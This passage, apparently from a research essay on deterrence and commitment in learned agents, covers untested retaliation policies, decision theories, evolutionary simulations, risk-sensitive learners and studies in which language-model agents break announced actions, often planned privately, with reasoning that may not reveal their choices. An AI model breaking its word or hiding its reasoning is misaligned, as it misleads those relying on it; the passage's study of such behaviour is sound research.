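The better a threat deters attacks, the less often the agent has to carry it out, and the less training it gets in what to do when attacked. If a threat reduces the chance of attack to one in a thousand per round, there is a 37% chance that a thousand rounds of training will contain no attacks. If the agent is a neural network, it will still respond in some way when an attack comes, but its response may depend mostly on what it learned in other situations.

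A tester who watches a thousand ordinary rounds also has a 37% chance of never seeing the response, and so may conclude that the agent is peaceful. Promises are easier to test because they come due more often.

The developer could stage attacks to get more data, but a staged attack happens whatever the defender's policy is. Training a standard learner on staged attacks would only teach it to hold fire sooner. A search over whole policies could tolerate many of them. If a fraction f of the rounds begins with a staged attack, the slope becomes

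(1 − f)(35 + 8r) − 10f

which stays positive for every r as long as f is below 7/9. Staged attacks are safer for testing, where they reveal what the agent would do without changing it. Even then, the agent might respond differently if it could tell a staged attack from a real one.

### Planning with evidence about oneself

Some agents start with a model of their environment and use it to plan. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider an agent that is itself part of the environment it models. A hidden state may influence both what the agent does and what it observes, so its own actions can be evidence about that state. After a history h of actions and observations, it could predict its next observation e in three ways:

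- action-evidential: P(e | h, next action)
- policy-evidential: P(e | h, next action, rest of the policy)
- causal: P(e | h, do(next action))

A causal agent gains nothing by considering the rest of its policy, because it never treats its own future actions as evidence. An evidential agent's choice, however, can depend on whether it considers its whole policy or only its next action. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. A policy-evidential agent treats the fact that it would not pet the kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent has no such evidence until it meets the kitten, so it sees the doctor.

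All three theories require a policy to choose the best action after every history. This prevents the defender from planning to retaliate, so all three lead to sophisticated choice. That includes the policy-evidential theory, which might seem to justify deterrence because it counts a whole policy as evidence about what will happen next. Everitt and colleagues consider a similar idea, in which an agent tries to make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. They answer that the requirement usually rules out such a plan, because the improbable act would not be the best one once it was raining.

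These agents may also pay to commit themselves in advance. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that would cost it another $2,000 if it took both boxes. The causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, and usually leaves with about $700,000 instead of $1,000. The evidential agents don't need the contract, because they would take one box anyway.

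### Selecting whole decision rules

Evolution is closer to a search over whole policies, because an agent's reproductive success depends on its whole record. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated evolution in populations with different types of agents. In each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1% changed type at random.

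In the first game, pairs of agents from a population of 10,000 played a prisoner's dilemma. Each got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator 1. A third of the agents always cooperated, a third always defected, in line with causal decision theory, and a third followed functional decision theory. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. The functional agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another functional agent. In the first generation they could expect 6.8 per round, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, and they came to dominate the population. When the signal was right only 60% of the time, the functional agents always defected, so they spread no faster than the defectors. An accuracy of about 65% was enough for them to take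 over eventually.

Topper's second game was Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The boxes held 10,000 and 1,000, and the predictor was right 99% of the time. A functional agent expects 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910, because it takes the 1,000 when it finds the larger box empty. A causal agent expects 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 11,000 = 1,100. Functional agents took over so quickly that starting with only causal agents made no difference after 200 generations. When Topper chose the payoffs and accuracy at random, functional agents quickly dominated in three of six runs. In a third game, where players tried to guess two thirds of the average guess, the population levelled off at about 78% functional and 22% causal agents.

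The simulation shows that a willingness to give up 1,000 after seeing a full box can spread because of its effect on predictions. But the agents did not learn this willingness; Topper programmed the functional agents to treat the prediction as dependent on their choice and gave them the predictor's true accuracy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) used a version with an opaque box to test an agent that scores whole policies. The agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, but it too knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start. Neither result answers Parfit's objection, since a disposition can spread even if acting on it is irrational. Topper's games also contain no threats.

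A developer could create similar selection without intending to. Suppose a company trains many agents with a standard algorithm and keeps the one with the highest total reward. If rivals can read the agents' policies, and one agent still retaliates because it never explored the alternative, that agent may well earn the most reward. The company would then have selected for retaliation even though its training algorithm worked against it.

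### Learners that weigh bad outcomes more heavily

A learner that optimizes something other than expected reward may have reason to change a policy it has already learned, even if nobody reacts to that policy. One such objective is conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome in, say, the worst tenth of cases. A developer might use it to make an agent avoid rare disasters.

Suppose an agent receives 10 with probability 0.5. Otherwise it must choose between 4 for certain and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1.

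| When the agent evaluates its options | Worst tenth if it gambles | Worst tenth if it takes the 4 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 4 |
| On reaching the choice | 0 | 4 |

At the start, a policy of gambling has a 5% chance of yielding nothing, so the worst tenth of cases is half zeros and half tens. If the agent reevaluates its options when it reaches the choice, the chance of getting nothing is 10%, so the worst tenth is all zeros. The agent therefore gambles if it keeps its original policy but takes the 4 if it replans. Hu and Zhou note that judging policies by the mean and variance of their outcomes also leads to inconsistency, because variance isn't linear in the probabilities.

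The agent can avoid this reversal by remembering a benchmark from its first calculation. The conditional value at risk of an outcome X in the worst fraction α of cases equals the highest value, over all benchmarks η, of

η − E[max(η − X, 0)] / α

For the policy of gambling, the best benchmark is 10. If the agent keeps that benchmark when it reaches the choice, the gamble falls short by an average of 1 (0.1 × 10) and the certain 4 falls short by 6, so the agent still gambles. With the benchmark fixed, the agent minimises an ordinary expected value, so the earlier proof applies again. Aryal and colleagues' agent, which judges policies by their worst case over a set of hypotheses, uses a related method. When an observation rules out a course of events, the agent keeps a record of what that course would have contributed.

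Remembering the benchmark settles how to carry out the original objective, but not whether one should still follow it. Someone who cares about the worst tenth of the cases that remain possible could reasonably prefer the 4. The same dispute arises over Raiffa's urn, and it has nothing to do with deterrence.

### Whether language models keep their word

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in six one-shot games to see whether they would act as they had announced. In one game, players decide how many fish to take from a shared lake. Each model saw what it and the other players had supposedly announced, then chose in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, and in most of these their written reasoning did not acknowledge that they were breaking a promise. But the experimenters had assigned the announcements,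 so the models had not chosen to make the promises they broke.

In a later experiment, the models wrote their own announcements. For *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds, with twenty trials of each setup. In every round, the agents planned privately, took turns announcing an action and then acted, with no penalty for breaking their announcements. When all five agents used the same model, how often they did so depended heavily on the game.

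| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, where the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 96.7%, where diners split the bill equally |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2%, the shared lake | 98.6%, where a bar is fun only if it is not crowded |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, where the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 61.9%, where someone must volunteer to bear a cost |

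In the games where agents broke the most announcements, their private plans had already described the departure more than 90% of the time. These agents resemble a defender that bluffs, rather than one that means its threat and reconsiders after an attack. In the volunteering game, however, GPT-5.2's private plans had described only 4.5% of its departures. Even there, the written plan may not show how the model arrived at its choice.

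Breaking an announcement did not always harm the group. When the Llama agents split a restaurant bill, they usually announced an expensive order and then chose a cheap one, which left everyone better off than if they had all ordered the expensive meal. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of that game but only 6% in the second. The agents could see earlier rounds and rated how much they trusted each other, so reputation may have influenced later choices.

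None of these announcements, such as an agent saying it will take two fish, was conditional on someone else acting first. In other experiments, one player chooses after another has moved. In the trust games of *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), a sender can give up 0, 4, 8 or 12 of its 12 points, and the receiver then decides how much to return. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) also uses a trust game, along with a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's choice. The second player in these games is in much the same position as the borrower, except that it has made no promise.

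The closest parallel to retaliation is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that in several studies language models rejected low offers, as people do, unless the instructions told them to act as purely rational maximisers. Rejecting a low offer costs the responder money and can't change the offer. But the models had not threatened to reject anything, and if they were acting on a preference for fairness, they may have preferred both players getting nothing to an unequal split.

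A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which a language model made a conditional threat or promise and then had to decide whether to carry it out once the condition was met. Such an experiment could give models the payoffs from the retaliation example and compare how often they retaliate when they have made the threat and when they have not. If both groups retaliated equally often, the threat would not explain the retaliation.

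### When to carry out a learned response

An agent may never have adopted its learned policy as a plan, so resolute choice may give it no reason to follow that policy. A theory that judges dispositions fits learned policies better, since training is an obvious opportunity to shape dispositions. Under policy selection, training that produced a response is at most weak evidence that the response belongs to the best policy.

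The evidence is weaker still if conditions have changed since training. Suppose the defender learned to retaliate against rivals that could examine its policy, but now faces rivals that know nothing about its policy and attack half the time. Its expected payoff is then 0.5 × (−110) = −55, worse than the −50 it would get by never retaliating. A developer could check for such a change before deployment by comparing how rivals treat agents with different policies.

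Others must also have been responding to the policy during training. Otherwise, the agent may have learned to retaliate by imitating people, or may have kept an untested habit. Such a response might still deter rivals after deployment, but its origin is no evidence that it will. How a response was learned matters less when the response is keeping a promise. If a company's software promises a supplier prompt payment and the supplier ships goods because of it, the supplier has relied on the promise regardless of how the software learned to make it.

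The reward used in training may also leave out something the operator cares about, such as the harm that retaliation does to bystanders. As with the new government in the earlier example, the policy may still be worth having by the operator's own values if that harm is not too great. But after an attack, the operator would have to accept the harm to carry out a threat it may never have known its agent was making.
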